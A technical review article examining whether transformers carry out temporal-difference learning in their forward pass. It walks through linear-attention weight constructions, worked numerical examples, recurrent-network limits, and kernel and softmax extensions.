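# Can a transformer's forward pass carry out temporal-difference learning? The evidence from layer outputs and weight scales

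## Temporal-difference learning, transformers and what "implement" means

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton published in 1988, is a reinforcement learning method for predicting how much reward lies ahead. After every step, without waiting for the final outcome, the learner compares its old prediction with a slightly better-informed one and moves the old one towards the new. The transformer is the neural network architecture behind current language models. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) argued that a transformer trained on many small prediction problems can come to perform TD learning inside its forward pass, the single run from input to output during which no weight changes. On this account, every layer performs one round of learning, so a 15-layer network performs 15 rounds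 before producing its output.

Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "doing TD learning" means.

### Values and TD errors

At each time step $t$ an agent finds itself in a state $S_t$, takes an action, collects a reward $R_{t+1}$ and moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$. Its policy is the rule, possibly a random one, by which it picks actions. Hold the policy fixed and the actions drop out of the picture. What remains is a chain of states that pays rewards along the way, a Markov reward process. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

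$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, sets how much less later rewards count. Policy evaluation is the task of estimating the value function $v$ from experience. Finding a good policy is a separate task, called control, which most of the theory about TD inside transformers does not cover.

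With many states a table of values becomes impractical. The usual shortcut is to describe each state by a list of $d$ numbers, its feature vector $\phi(s)$, and to estimate the value as a weighted sum of them, $w^\top \phi(s)$. Learning then means finding a good $w$. After each step the learner computes the TD error,

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, w^\top \phi(S_{t+1}) - w^\top \phi(S_t),$$

and the simplest version of the method, TD(0), makes the change

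$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, \delta_t\, \phi(S_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the estimate for the present state is 5, the step pays 1, the estimate for the next state is 6 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The better-informed guess is $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$, so the TD error is 1.4 and the estimate for the present state goes up.

Batch TD(0) works on a fixed set of $n$ transitions. It averages $\delta_j\,\phi(S_j)$ over the whole set, uses the average to update $w$ once, recomputes all the TD errors with the new $w$, and repeats. This version is relevant to transformers because a transformer's input is a fixed set of data and its layers perform the repeated updates.

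### TD does not minimise the TD error

TD resembles gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, in which each step moves the weights in the direction that most reduces some error. The squared TD error depends on $w$ through two estimates, one for the present state and one for the next. TD updates $w$ as if only the first depended on it, treating the next state's estimate as a fixed target even though it also changes when $w$ does. For this reason TD is called a "semi-gradient" method. Gradient descent on the squared TD error would take both estimates into account, which is a different algorithm called residual gradient.

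So where does TD come to rest? Batch TD stops when

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \delta_j\, \phi(S_j) = 0,$$

that is, when the TD errors, multiplied by the features, average out to zero. Individual TD errors can stay large.

A small game shows the difference. Play starts in state A and moves to B or C on the toss of a fair coin, with no reward. The game then ends, with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. There is no discounting, and each state has its own feature. The correct values are ½ for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With these values, the TD error on leaving A is always +½ or −½, because the coin toss is unpredictable. These errors cancel on average, and the errors on leaving B and C are zero, so TD leaves the values unchanged on average. The mean squared TD error over the two steps of the game is 1/8. If the values of B and C are changed to ¾ and ¼, the error on leaving A shrinks from ½ to ¼ in size,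 while the errors on leaving B and C grow from zero to ¼. The mean squared error falls to 1/16, but the values are now wrong. TD would push B's value back up towards 1, because the error on leaving B is always +¼.

The phrase "TD-error minimisation" is therefore loose. *One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines its update as semi-gradient, not exact gradient descent on the squared error, but elsewhere it describes an earlier result as gradient descent on "the temporal-difference (TD) loss" and its own experiments as convergence of that loss. Taking this wording literally is misleading. With random transitions, squared TD errors that level off above zero do not necessarily mean that learning has failed, and the errors can fall without the values being right.

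The point has a mathematical side that matters later. On average over transitions from a state $S$ to a next state $S'$ with reward $R$, one TD step changes $w$ by $\alpha(b - Aw)$, where

$$b = \mathbb{E}[R\,\phi(S)], \qquad A = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(S)\,(\phi(S) - \gamma\phi(S'))^\top\right].$$

Gradient descent on a function would require $A$ to be symmetric, and in general it isn't. Convergence therefore needs its own proof, which exists for linear features when states are sampled as often as the policy visits them. The weights converge to the TD fixed point, $w = A^{-1}b$, which need not give the best available estimate. Its mean squared value error (the squared gap between estimated and true values, weighted by how often each state occurs) can be up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest error the features allow, or ten times for $\gamma = 0.9$. If the features can represent the true values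 exactly, that smallest error is zero, so the fixed point's error is zero too. Otherwise, even a network that ran TD perfectly would level off with some error.

### A transformer layer as a correction

A transformer takes in a matrix, which one can read as a row of columns, and each layer adds something to it:

$$Z_{l+1} = Z_l + \text{Attn}(Z_l).$$

In the work on TD, each of the first $n$ columns holds one observed transition: the features of a state, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward. These are the context columns. The last column, the query, holds the state whose value the network should estimate, plus an empty slot where the answer builds up. The layer's output is a correction to what was already there, and "old estimate plus correction" is also the form of a learning rule. (Standard layers contain a feed-forward network and a normalisation step as well. Most of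 the proofs leave these out.)

Attention computes the correction. For each column it scores how well every other column matches, by an inner product between transformed versions of the two, and then adds up the columns' contents in proportion to the scores. Ordinary softmax attention first exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one. Linear attention skips that and uses the raw scores:

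$$\text{LinAttn}(Z) = P Z M (Z^\top Q Z).$$

Training sets the matrices $P$ and $Q$. The fixed mask $M$ stops the query column from feeding back into the context. The name "linear attention" is slightly misleading, since $Z$ appears three times in the product and the output is therefore a cubic function of the input. Linear attention is easier to analyze than softmax attention because one can follow its sums and products exactly through many layers. But nearly all the models people use have the softmax, and Wang and colleagues list this difference among the limitations of their work.

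Why would attention suit TD at all? One batch TD step changes the estimate for a query state $s$ by

$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_j \delta_j\; \phi(S_j)^\top \phi(s),$$

a sum over past transitions in which each TD error counts in proportion to how much its state resembles the query. A sum over context columns weighted by inner products is what linear attention computes.

### The idea began with regression

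In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without changing its weights. Around the end of 2022, two groups working in parallel proposed that the model's forward pass runs a familiar learning algorithm on those examples.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights with which a single linear attention layer reproduces one step of gradient descent on a regression problem. A layer cannot change the weights of a regression model, because no such model exists as a separate object inside the network. It can change the data. Adding $\Delta W$ to the model's weights $W$ leaves the same errors as keeping $W$ and subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from each target $y_i$, and the subtraction is something attention can do. They then trained such a layer from scratch on random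 regression tasks. Its predictions came out almost identical to those of one gradient step, including on inputs larger than any in training, and when they blended the trained weights with the hand-written ones the loss stayed the same. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the problem. The group expected all this to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

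The other group, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), got a different result in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, using softmax transformers of up to 16 layers. On problems without noise, their best model agreed closely with ordinary least squares, the exact solution, and considerably less closely with one step of gradient descent. They also gave proofs by construction for gradient descent and ridge regression, which show what size of network suffices to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm.

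Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, challenged the extension of this idea from toy regression to real language models. They pointed out that gradient descent on a batch ignores the order of the examples, while LLaMA-7B's predictions change when the order of the prompt's examples changes. They concluded that the equivalence remained an open hypothesis. Batch TD also ignores order, so the same test applies to it in principle. But the test is uninformative for the linear transformer described above, because each of its context columns carries a complete transition and its output doesn't depend on the order of the columns, whatever the weights are.

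Examples in a prompt shift a language model's attention outputs, and earlier researchers had measured how closely the direction of that shift matches the shift from fine-tuning on the same examples. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) applied this measure to an untrained network, which cannot learn in context, and it scored at least as high as the trained network on four of five datasets. On another measure, which compares changes in the attention patterns, the trained network scored higher on three of the five. Deutch and colleagues were challenging the strong thesis that in-context learning mimics fine-tuning of the whole model, and they say explicitly that the regression results concern a small implicit model instead. Even so, similarity scores in the regression work also need to be compared with a suitable baseline.

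Moving from regression to TD required new proofs because TD is not gradient descent and its targets change whenever its estimates do. Each layer therefore has to update the estimate for every next state in the context, as well as the answer for the query.

### In-context reinforcement learning

In the behavioural sense, an agent does in-context reinforcement learning if it gets better at a new task as its record of experience with that task grows, while its weights stay fixed. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more strictly, for a reinforcement learning algorithm running in the forward pass, and calls the visible gain "in-context improvement". A later survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), defines the term by behaviour and requires only some computation with the same effect. The looser definition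 is safer here because the stricter one assumes that the forward pass runs a reinforcement learning algorithm, which is the point in question.

Improvement with context has other possible causes. Moeini and colleagues discuss one for the early agents of this kind, which did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks. The network may identify which training task the new one resembles and then act as if it were in that task. More experience would make the identification more reliable and improve the agent's behaviour without any learning algorithm.

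Wang and colleagues ran a 15-layer transformer with a single set of weights on 300 randomly generated policy evaluation tasks, and the average value error fell as the context grew. They argue that their setting rules out memorised values, and they call a policy evaluation algorithm in the forward pass "the only plausible explanation". They may be right, but the algorithm need not be TD. The error would fall in much the same way if the network collected the transitions and computed $A^{-1}b$ in one step.

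How the network was trained also matters. Some researchers train a transformer to imitate the recorded learning histories of a reinforcement learning algorithm, so it is unsurprising if the transformer behaves like that algorithm. Wang and colleagues trained theirs only to predict values well, using ordinary TD on many random tasks. This outer TD changes the network's weights during training, while the inner TD, if it exists, changes only the numbers passing through the layers and starts afresh with each input. For language models, *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) argues that their use of past attempts and rewards in a prompt is closer to ordinary in-context learning than to reinforcement learning.

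### Three claims

Someone who writes that a transformer "implements TD" may mean any of these:

1. **Existence.** Some setting of the weights makes the forward pass carry out TD.
2. **Training.** Ordinary training finds such a setting.
3. **Mechanism.** This trained model, given this input, gets its answer by TD.

Several proofs settle the existence claim. Wang and colleagues gave explicit weights and proved that, for any context, the answer slot after layer $l$ equals the result of $l$ rounds of batch TD, apart from a minus sign. Equality at every layer is a demanding sense of "implement". Matching only the final output would be much easier, since a wide enough network can approximate almost any function in one way or another. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) proves the same kind of result for softmax transformers and a modified TD rule.

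The robot-arm experiments of He and colleagues are also evidence only for existence, because the group set the attention weights by hand, following their own proof, and trained only the scaling of each layer's correction. The results suggest that the construction works on harder problems, but not that training would have found it. Existence also doesn't make TD likely in a network whose weights weren't set by hand, because Wang and colleagues proved that transformers can run several other policy evaluation algorithms.

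The basic experiment for the training claim is to start from random weights, leave every entry free to change, and examine the weights that training produces. Theory can help, but its results differ a lot in strength. Wang and colleagues proved, for one layer and the average training update, that once training enters a certain family of weights, it never leaves. They left open whether training gets there. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the TD weights are a global minimiser of the pretraining loss, but there may be others, and the proof doesn't guarantee that training reaches this one. For SARSA, a relative of TD that values actions, *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) proves in one theorem that the weights exist and separately analyses when training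 converges to them.

The mechanism claim is the hardest to establish. If a linear transformer's trained weights equalled the hand-written ones exactly, the existence proof would establish the mechanism for every input. Trained weights only come close, and small discrepancies can add up over many layers. For a network whose weights resemble no known construction, the remaining options are to read off a value estimate after each layer, compare the size of the weights with the learning rates TD would need, or alter an intermediate quantity and check whether the output changes as TD predicts. Agreement at the last layer is weak evidence, because a direct solver and a long run of TD reach the same fixed point. The test has to compare the intermediate estimates with TD's on several kinds of input, and use an untrained network as a baseline.

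## Linear attention: weights that make each layer one TD step

The weights that prove that linear attention can carry out TD learning are almost all zeros, and a reader can work out by hand what they do to a prompt. The prompt that Wang and colleagues use has no place to store a weight vector $w$. The layers can instead update the numbers that depend on $w$, which are the TD error of every transition in the context and the value estimate for the query.

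### The prompt and the two matrices

Write $\phi_j$ for the features of the state in which transition $j$ starts, $\phi_j'$ for those of the state in which it ends, $r_j$ for the reward, and $\phi_q$ for the features of the query state. The prompt $Z_0$ consists of $n$ context columns $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and the query column $z_q$:

$$z_j = \begin{bmatrix} \phi_j \\ \gamma\phi_j' \\ r_j \end{bmatrix}, \qquad z_q = \begin{bmatrix} \phi_q \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

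With $d$ features each column has $2d+1$ entries. The zero at the bottom of $z_q$ is the answer slot.

The prompt's layout simplifies the task by putting a state, its successor and the reward in each column. Raw experience is a sequence of states and rewards that would first have to be grouped this way. The prompt also supplies the discount factor, so the same weights work for any $\gamma$.

Each layer then adds $\frac{1}{n}\text{LinAttn}(Z_l)$ to its input $Z_l$, with

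$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Q_l = \begin{bmatrix} -C_l^\top & C_l^\top & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The only nonzero entry in $P$ is a 1 in the bottom-right corner. $C_l$ can be any $d \times d$ matrix, and in the simplest case it is $\alpha I$, a step size times the identity. With four features, $P$ and $Q_l$ each have 81 entries, and $Q_l$ then has eight nonzero ones.

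Theorem 1 of the paper is the exact form of the existence claim. After $l$ layers the answer slot contains $-w_l^\top \phi_q$. The vector $w_l$ starts at zero, and each layer changes it by

$$w_{l+1} - w_l = C_l\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_{j,l}\,\phi_j,$$

where $\delta_{j,l}$ is the TD error of transition $j$ under the weights $w_l$.

With $C_l = \alpha I$ this is batch TD(0) with step size $\alpha$.

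### Why a layer amounts to one step

The matrix $P$ multiplies everything except the bottom row by zero, so each layer adds its correction to the bottom row only. The features stay as they were in the prompt, however deep the network is.

For a context column $k$, let $u_k = \gamma\phi_k' - \phi_k$. The query column has zeros where the next state's features would be, so $u_q = -\phi_q$. Multiplying out $Z_l^\top Q_l Z_l$ gives an attention score of $(C_l\phi_i)^\top u_k$ between context column $i$ and any column $k$. This score depends on the columns only through their features, so if all layers share the same $C$, the scores are the same at every layer.

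Now let $y_l^{(k)}$ be the bottom entry of column $k$ after $l$ layers. The layer adds up the bottom entries of the context columns, weighted by their scores:

$$y_{l+1}^{(k)} = y_l^{(k)} + \left[\frac{1}{n}\, C_l \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_l^{(i)} \phi_i\right]^\top u_k.$$

The mask $M$ keeps the query out of the sum. The expression in square brackets is the proof's main ingredient, because it doesn't depend on $k$: every column receives a correction built from the same vector. Call the running total of these vectors $w_l$, starting from zero. Then

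$$y_l^{(k)} = y_0^{(k)} + w_l^\top u_k.$$

For a context column, which starts with its reward at the bottom, the formula gives $r_k + \gamma w_l^\top\phi_k' - w_l^\top\phi_k$, the TD error of that transition under the weights $w_l$. The bottom entries of the context columns are therefore the current TD errors, so the bracket is exactly one batch TD step, and $w_l$ is the weight vector that batch TD reaches after $l$ steps. For the query column, the formula gives $-w_l^\top\phi_q$. This completes the proof, which uses no approximations.

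The minus sign appears because the arithmetic treats the query as one more transition, with zero reward and a next state whose features are all zero. The TD error of that transition is zero plus zero minus the value estimate, so Wang and colleagues flip the sign when they read off the output.

In a network with these weights, the context columns should therefore contain the TD errors that go with each successive answer. Anyone with access to the intermediate layers can check both the answers and the errors.

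The proof also assumes very little about the prompt. The query column needs its two zeros, but the context columns can hold any numbers. They need not come from a single trajectory, or even from a Markov process. The theorem guarantees that the network applies the TD formula to whatever it receives, but not that the result is a good estimate.

### What the matrix C can and cannot do

When $C_l$ is not a multiple of the identity, it scales the update differently in different directions, which gives preconditioned TD. $C_l$ can also vary from layer to layer, like a learning rate schedule.

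The choice of $C_l$ is limited because it is part of the weights, which are fixed before the network sees a prompt. To reach the TD fixed point in one step, the first layer would need $C_0 = \hat{A}^{-1}$, where $\hat{A}$ is the average of $\phi_j(\phi_j - \gamma\phi_j')^\top$ over the transitions in the prompt. This average varies from prompt to prompt, so no fixed $C_0$ works in general. One layer of this construction therefore can't implement the direct solver, which is the main rival to TD as an explanation for a good final answer.

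$P$ and $Q$ affect the network's output only through their product, so the step size comes from the corner entry of $P$ multiplied by the diagonal of $Q$, and neither number determines it alone. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, as does reversing the sign of both. The same is true of the SARSA weights in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*.

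In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues omit the factor $1/n$, so a layer sums the transitions' contributions instead of averaging them. On a prompt with 30 transitions, the same matrices therefore produce a step 30 times as large.

### Two states worked by hand

Take two states. A leads to B with a reward of 1, and B leads back to A with a reward of 0. The discount is 0.5, the step size is 1, and each state has its own feature, so that the two entries of $w$ are simply the two value estimates. The context holds one transition of each kind. With A as the query, the prompt is

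$$Z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

At the first layer, only the first column contributes, because the others have 0 in the bottom row. Its score is −1 with itself, 0.5 with the second column and −1 with the query. The layer halves these scores, since there are two transitions, and adds them to the bottom row, which changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.25, −0.5). The network's estimate for A is then 0.5.

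At the second layer both context columns contribute. The second column's scores are 0.5 with the first column, −1 with itself and 0 with the query. The bottom row becomes (0.3125, 0.25, −0.75), which gives an estimate of 0.75. Further layers go on in the same way:

| Layers completed | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | TD error on leaving A | TD error on leaving B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
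| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.906 | 0.25 | 0.219 | 0.203 |
| 4 | 1.016 | 0.352 | 0.160 | 0.156 |
| Limit | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, B's TD error starts at zero, rises to 0.25, stays there for a layer and then begins to fall. It starts at zero only because B's reward is zero and A's estimate is still zero, so B's estimate of zero matches its target. Once A's estimate rises, B's is too low. This is normal for TD, because its targets move with its estimates. A test that required every TD error to shrink at every layer would therefore reject a trained network that runs TD perfectly.

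The table also shows that B's estimate doesn't change in the first layer, because the only reward lies one step further on. With separate features for each state, a reward that arrives $k$ steps after a state's immediate reward cannot affect that state's estimate until layer $k+1$.

For a variant of batch TD this has an exact form, which Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use as their starting point. If the update for each state is divided by how often that state occurs in the data, the estimate after $l$ rounds is

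$$\hat v_l = \sum_{j=0}^{l-1} (\gamma \hat P)^j\, \hat r,$$

where $\hat P$ and $\hat r$ are the transition frequencies and average rewards in the data. In words, it is the discounted reward to expect over the next $l$ steps, with everything after that ignored. In the example each state makes up half the data, so the variant is the same as a step size of 2, and the estimates run (1, 0), (1, 0.5), (1.25, 0.5).

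A step size of 3 is too large: the estimates run (1.5, 0), (0.75, 1.125), (1.97, 0) and swing more and more widely. Theorem 1 still holds, so the transformer diverges exactly as TD does. With a reasonable step size, how fast the error falls depends on TD itself.

### The one-layer case

For a network with a single layer, Wang and colleagues found that a simpler $Q$ is enough. Their Corollary 1 drops the second block:

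$$Q_0 = \begin{bmatrix} -C_0^\top & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The block they drop multiplies the next state's features. The query column has only zeros there, so the block never affects the query directly. It updates the context columns' TD errors for the following layer, which a one-layer network doesn't have.

The starting point has to be $w_0 = 0$, since only then do the TD errors equal the rewards, which the prompt supplies. The single step comes out as

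$$w_1 = \frac{1}{n}\, C_0 \sum_{j} r_j\, \phi_j.$$

This formula contains neither the next state nor $\gamma$. It is the first step of TD, but also the first step of gradient descent on a regression that predicts the immediate reward from the features. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) gives the same expression, with a regression target in place of the reward, for what linear attention learns on regression tasks. A one-layer network with these weights therefore provides no evidence that a transformer uses bootstrapping (learning values from other values), which distinguishes TD from regression.

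If the simpler layer were repeated, the context columns would hold $r_k - w^\top\phi_k$, which is a regression error. In the two-state example, the estimates would be (0.5, 0), (0.75, 0), (0.875, 0) and so on, converging to (1, 0). These are the immediate rewards, so B's estimate would not converge to its value of 2/3.

The same applies to the last layer of a deep network whose layers have their own weights. Nothing uses the context columns' TD errors after that layer, so its second block can take any value without changing the answer. A comparison with the hand-written weights is therefore too strict if it counts a trained network's missing block there as a mismatch.

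### Other places to keep the TD errors

This prompt starts the weights at zero, but other prompts avoid this. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, put the weight vector into the last column, next to a constant 1. One linear attention layer then performs an exact batch TD step from any $w$ and outputs the new $w$. The model appends this output to the prompt as a new column and runs again, so the same layer performs $k$ TD steps by generating $k$ columns. This is a simple form of chain-of-thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before it answers.

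In Wang and colleagues' construction, the attention score measures how similar two states are, and the content that attention moves is a TD error. With Xie and colleagues' weights, the score between a context column and the last column equals the TD error of the context column's transition, and the content is the feature vector of that column's state. Both layers compute the same sum of products, but in Xie and colleagues' layer the TD errors exist only as attention scores and are never stored in a column.

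The SARSA construction in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* also uses this second arrangement. An agent improving its policy needs the updated weights to choose new actions, and a value estimate for one query state would not be enough.

Zhao and colleagues keep the same $P$ and $Q$ (with $C = I$ and no factor $1/n$) but apply them to a compressed context. Extra attention heads first merge the raw transitions into one column per state, then merge those columns into fewer. Besides ordinary attention, this requires an operation that computes reciprocals and a way to discard columns between stages.

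They also proved that the smallest compressed prompt that reproduces the first $L$ rounds of TD exactly has as many columns as there are linearly independent vectors among $\hat r, \gamma\hat P\hat r, \dots, (\gamma\hat P)^{L-1}\hat r$, provided that one fixed linear map turns the columns' contents into values. In a test with 2,000 transitions, 24 states and 30 rounds, 12 columns were enough, and they took up 2.49 KiB, compared with 383 KiB for the full prompt.

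In the compressed network, the bottom row contains coordinates of the average TD errors in a new basis. The value estimates after each layer still match TD exactly, but a researcher who looked in a column for the TD error of a single transition would not find it. Failing to find TD errors in the columns is therefore weak evidence against TD, unless the researcher has reason to expect the layout of the original construction.

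### Residual gradient, TD(λ) and average reward

Small changes to the weights or the mask make the transformer carry out other algorithms. Wang and colleagues worked out three, but left open whether training ever produces any of them.

Residual gradient, the algorithm that really does descend the squared TD error, needs one more row of blocks in $Q$:

$$Q_l^{\text{RG}} = \begin{bmatrix} -C_l^\top & C_l^\top & 0 \\ C_l^\top & -C_l^\top & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

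The bottom row still contains TD errors, but the update direction changes from $\phi_j$ to $\phi_j - \gamma\phi_j'$. In the two-state example, the first layer now gives (0.5, −0.25) instead of TD's (0.5, 0). B's estimate becomes negative even though no reward is negative, because lowering it is one way to shrink the error on leaving A. Both algorithms end up at (4/3, 2/3) in this example, since all TD errors can reach zero together. The two can therefore be distinguished by the first layer's output or by the weights, but not by the final output of a deep enough network.

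TD(λ) extends TD by using each TD error to also update recently visited states, with weaker updates for earlier visits. $P$ and $Q$ stay the same, but the mask changes. Its context part, which was the identity for TD(0), now has ones on the diagonal and $\lambda, \lambda^2, \lambda^3, \dots$ below it, so that later columns incorporate the features of earlier states. The order of the columns therefore matters, unlike in TD(0).

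The construction mistakenly makes the influence of earlier states fade by a factor of $\lambda$ per step, instead of the $\gamma\lambda$ in the standard definition, which the paper gives in its background section. Putting $\gamma\lambda$ into the mask easily fixes this, but the mask then depends on the discount factor, unlike the weights for TD(0).

Average-reward TD needs a more complex construction. It has no discount factor and estimates how much better than average the rewards after a given state are, so the learner has to track an average reward alongside $w$. The construction adds a row of zeros to the prompt as scratch space and uses two attention heads, which are attention computations that run side by side in one layer. One head has a mask that subtracts from each reward the average of the rewards up to that point. The other head works on the scratch row, where $w^\top\phi_j' - w^\top\phi_j$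 accumulates. The layer adds the two heads' results. Each TD error is split between two rows, and the answer appears at the end of the scratch row.

Q-learning, which learns the values of the best actions, poses a different problem because its target contains the maximum over the next actions, which is not a sum of products. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) uses two softmax layers to replace the maximum with an average weighted heavily towards the best action. This average is below the true maximum unless the actions tie, so the match with Q-learning is approximate, whereas the results for linear attention are exact.

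### Why a linear recurrent network falls short

Recurrent networks were the usual choice for sequences before transformers. They take in one column at a time and carry a hidden state forward. Wang and colleagues asked whether the simplest kind could do the same job, and their answer for a linear one is no. Such a network updates its hidden state by

$$a_{t+1} = W_x x_t + W_a a_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the column at step $t$. Starting from zero and unrolling the recursion, one finds that the final prediction has the form $\sum_t v_t^\top x_t$, with vectors $v_t$ that depend only on the network's weights. Each column makes its own separate contribution, and no column's content ever multiplies another's. Stacking several linear layers doesn't help, because the result still has this form.

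They conclude that such a network cannot construct the TD error. Taken literally that is a little too strong. For one fixed $w$, the TD error is a linear function of the column, and a linear network can compute it. What the network cannot do is let $w$ depend on the context, or weight each error by how much its state resembles the query. Already the first TD step from zero shows the problem. Its prediction is

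$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_j r_j\, \phi_j^\top\phi_q,$$

a product of three entries of the prompt. Double every number in the prompt and this grows eightfold, while the output of a linear recurrent network only doubles.

Wang and colleagues speculate that recurrent networks with common nonlinearities such as tanh or ReLU can't implement TD either. The argument above doesn't cover those networks, or recurrent networks that multiply their inputs.

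Tian, Sushma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in the Recurrent State*, built one of the latter kind for regression. Its hidden state is a matrix $S$. The network adds the product $y_t x_t^\top$ of each target and input to $S$, and predicts by multiplying $S$ by the next input. Although the recurrence is linear in $S$, one block performs a full step of gradient descent starting from zero, and each further block performs another step. The network also uses a sliding window of three tokens to bring an input, its target and the next input together, whereas the TD prompt already groups them. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* found that recurrent networks with multiplicative gates learn the same one-step algorithm in training.

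Replacing the targets with rewards and the inputs with features turns this into the one-layer TD step. The first step therefore depends crucially on multiplication, which attention provides but other mechanisms can too. Later TD steps also need the features of the next states, which neither of these regression results covers.

### The numerical check

Proofs with this many blocks and signs are easy to get wrong, so Wang and colleagues also checked their equations numerically. For Theorem 1, they generated a random prompt and random matrices $C_l$, ran the transformer layer by layer and preconditioned batch TD round by round, and recorded the gap between the answer slot and $-w_l^\top\phi_q$. They did the same for the other three algorithms, with 30 random seeds and up to 40 layers.

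After 40 layers the gap was still around $10^{-10}$. It wasn't exactly zero because computers round numbers, and it sometimes grew with depth as the rounding errors added up.

This check tests only the algebra. The matrices were written by hand or drawn at random, so the agreement does not show that training produces matrices like them. The check also compares the network with the updates stated in the paper, not with the textbook algorithms, so it could not have revealed the missing $\gamma$ in TD(λ).

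## Softmax and kernel attention: the same idea without the linear simplification

The proof for linear attention depends on splitting the inner product of $\phi_i$ with $\gamma\phi_k' - \phi_k$ into two similarities, one between state $i$ and the state where transition $k$ ends, and the other between state $i$ and the state where it starts. This split lets a single head correct both value estimates in a TD error at once. The proof fails once the scores pass through an exponential, because the exponential of a difference doesn't split this way. In May 2026, two groups published different workarounds, one using exponential attention and the other using ordinary softmax.

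### Kernel TD

A kernel is a function $\kappa(x, y)$ that scores how similar two states are. It has to be symmetric, and it has to equal the inner product of some feature vectors of the two states, although these vectors can be infinitely long and nobody needs to write them down. The exponential kernel,

$$\kappa(x,y) = \exp(x^\top y/\tau),$$

meets both conditions. Its power series contains $x^\top y$, the square of $x^\top y$, the cube and so on, so its hidden features include all products of the state's coordinates. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the kernel distinguishes between states: the lower it is, the faster similarity falls off.

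Kernel TD uses this score to decide which estimates a TD error should change. After one pass over the data, the estimate for every state $x$ becomes

$$V_{l+1}(x) = V_l(x) + \alpha \sum_j \delta_{j,l}\, \kappa(S_j, x).$$

A transition that turns out better than expected raises the value estimates for the state it started from and for similar states, in proportion to their similarity to it.

Berthier, Kobeissi and Bach (2022), in *A Non-asymptotic Analysis of Non-parametric Temporal-Difference Learning*, studied the version of kernel TD that processes one transition at a time. They point out that it includes two older algorithms as special cases. If the kernel is 1 for identical states and 0 otherwise, each state's value is updated only by visits to that state, as in TD with a table of values. If the kernel is the inner product of a given set of features, the result is linear TD. Kernel TD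 is therefore linear TD using the kernel's implicit features, and it is still a semi-gradient method.

*Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (Cheng, Chen and Sra, 2023) had already shown that attention can supply the kernel for regression. When the function that computes the attention scores is a kernel, a layer can perform one step of gradient descent on the predicted function itself, and the network's prediction matches gradient descent's at every layer. The paper also proved that if the data come from a Gaussian process (a standard random model of smooth functions) with the same kernel, the predictions approach the best possible ones as the network gets deeper. For TD, the layer must also update the estimate for each next state.

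### Exponential attention with two heads

Xiang Cheng also worked on *One for All*, in which He and colleagues add the missing update by giving it a head of its own. Each context column holds a state $s_i$, the next state $s_i'$ and, at the bottom, a number $b_i$ that starts out as the reward. Both heads compare states with the exponential kernel and collect the $b_j$ of all context columns. They differ in which part of the receiving column they look at:

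- The first head compares each $s_j$ with the present state $s_i$ and adds $-\alpha_l \sum_j b_j\, \kappa(s_j, s_i)$ to $b_i$.
- The second head compares each $s_j$ with the next state $s_i'$ and adds $\gamma\alpha_l \sum_j b_j\, \kappa(s_j, s_i')$ to $b_i$.

If $b_i$ is the TD error before the layer, the first head adds the change in $-V(s_i)$ and the second adds the change in $\gamma V(s_i')$. Their sum is exactly the change in the TD error, so $b_i$ is still the TD error after the layer. He et al. prove that this holds for every layer.

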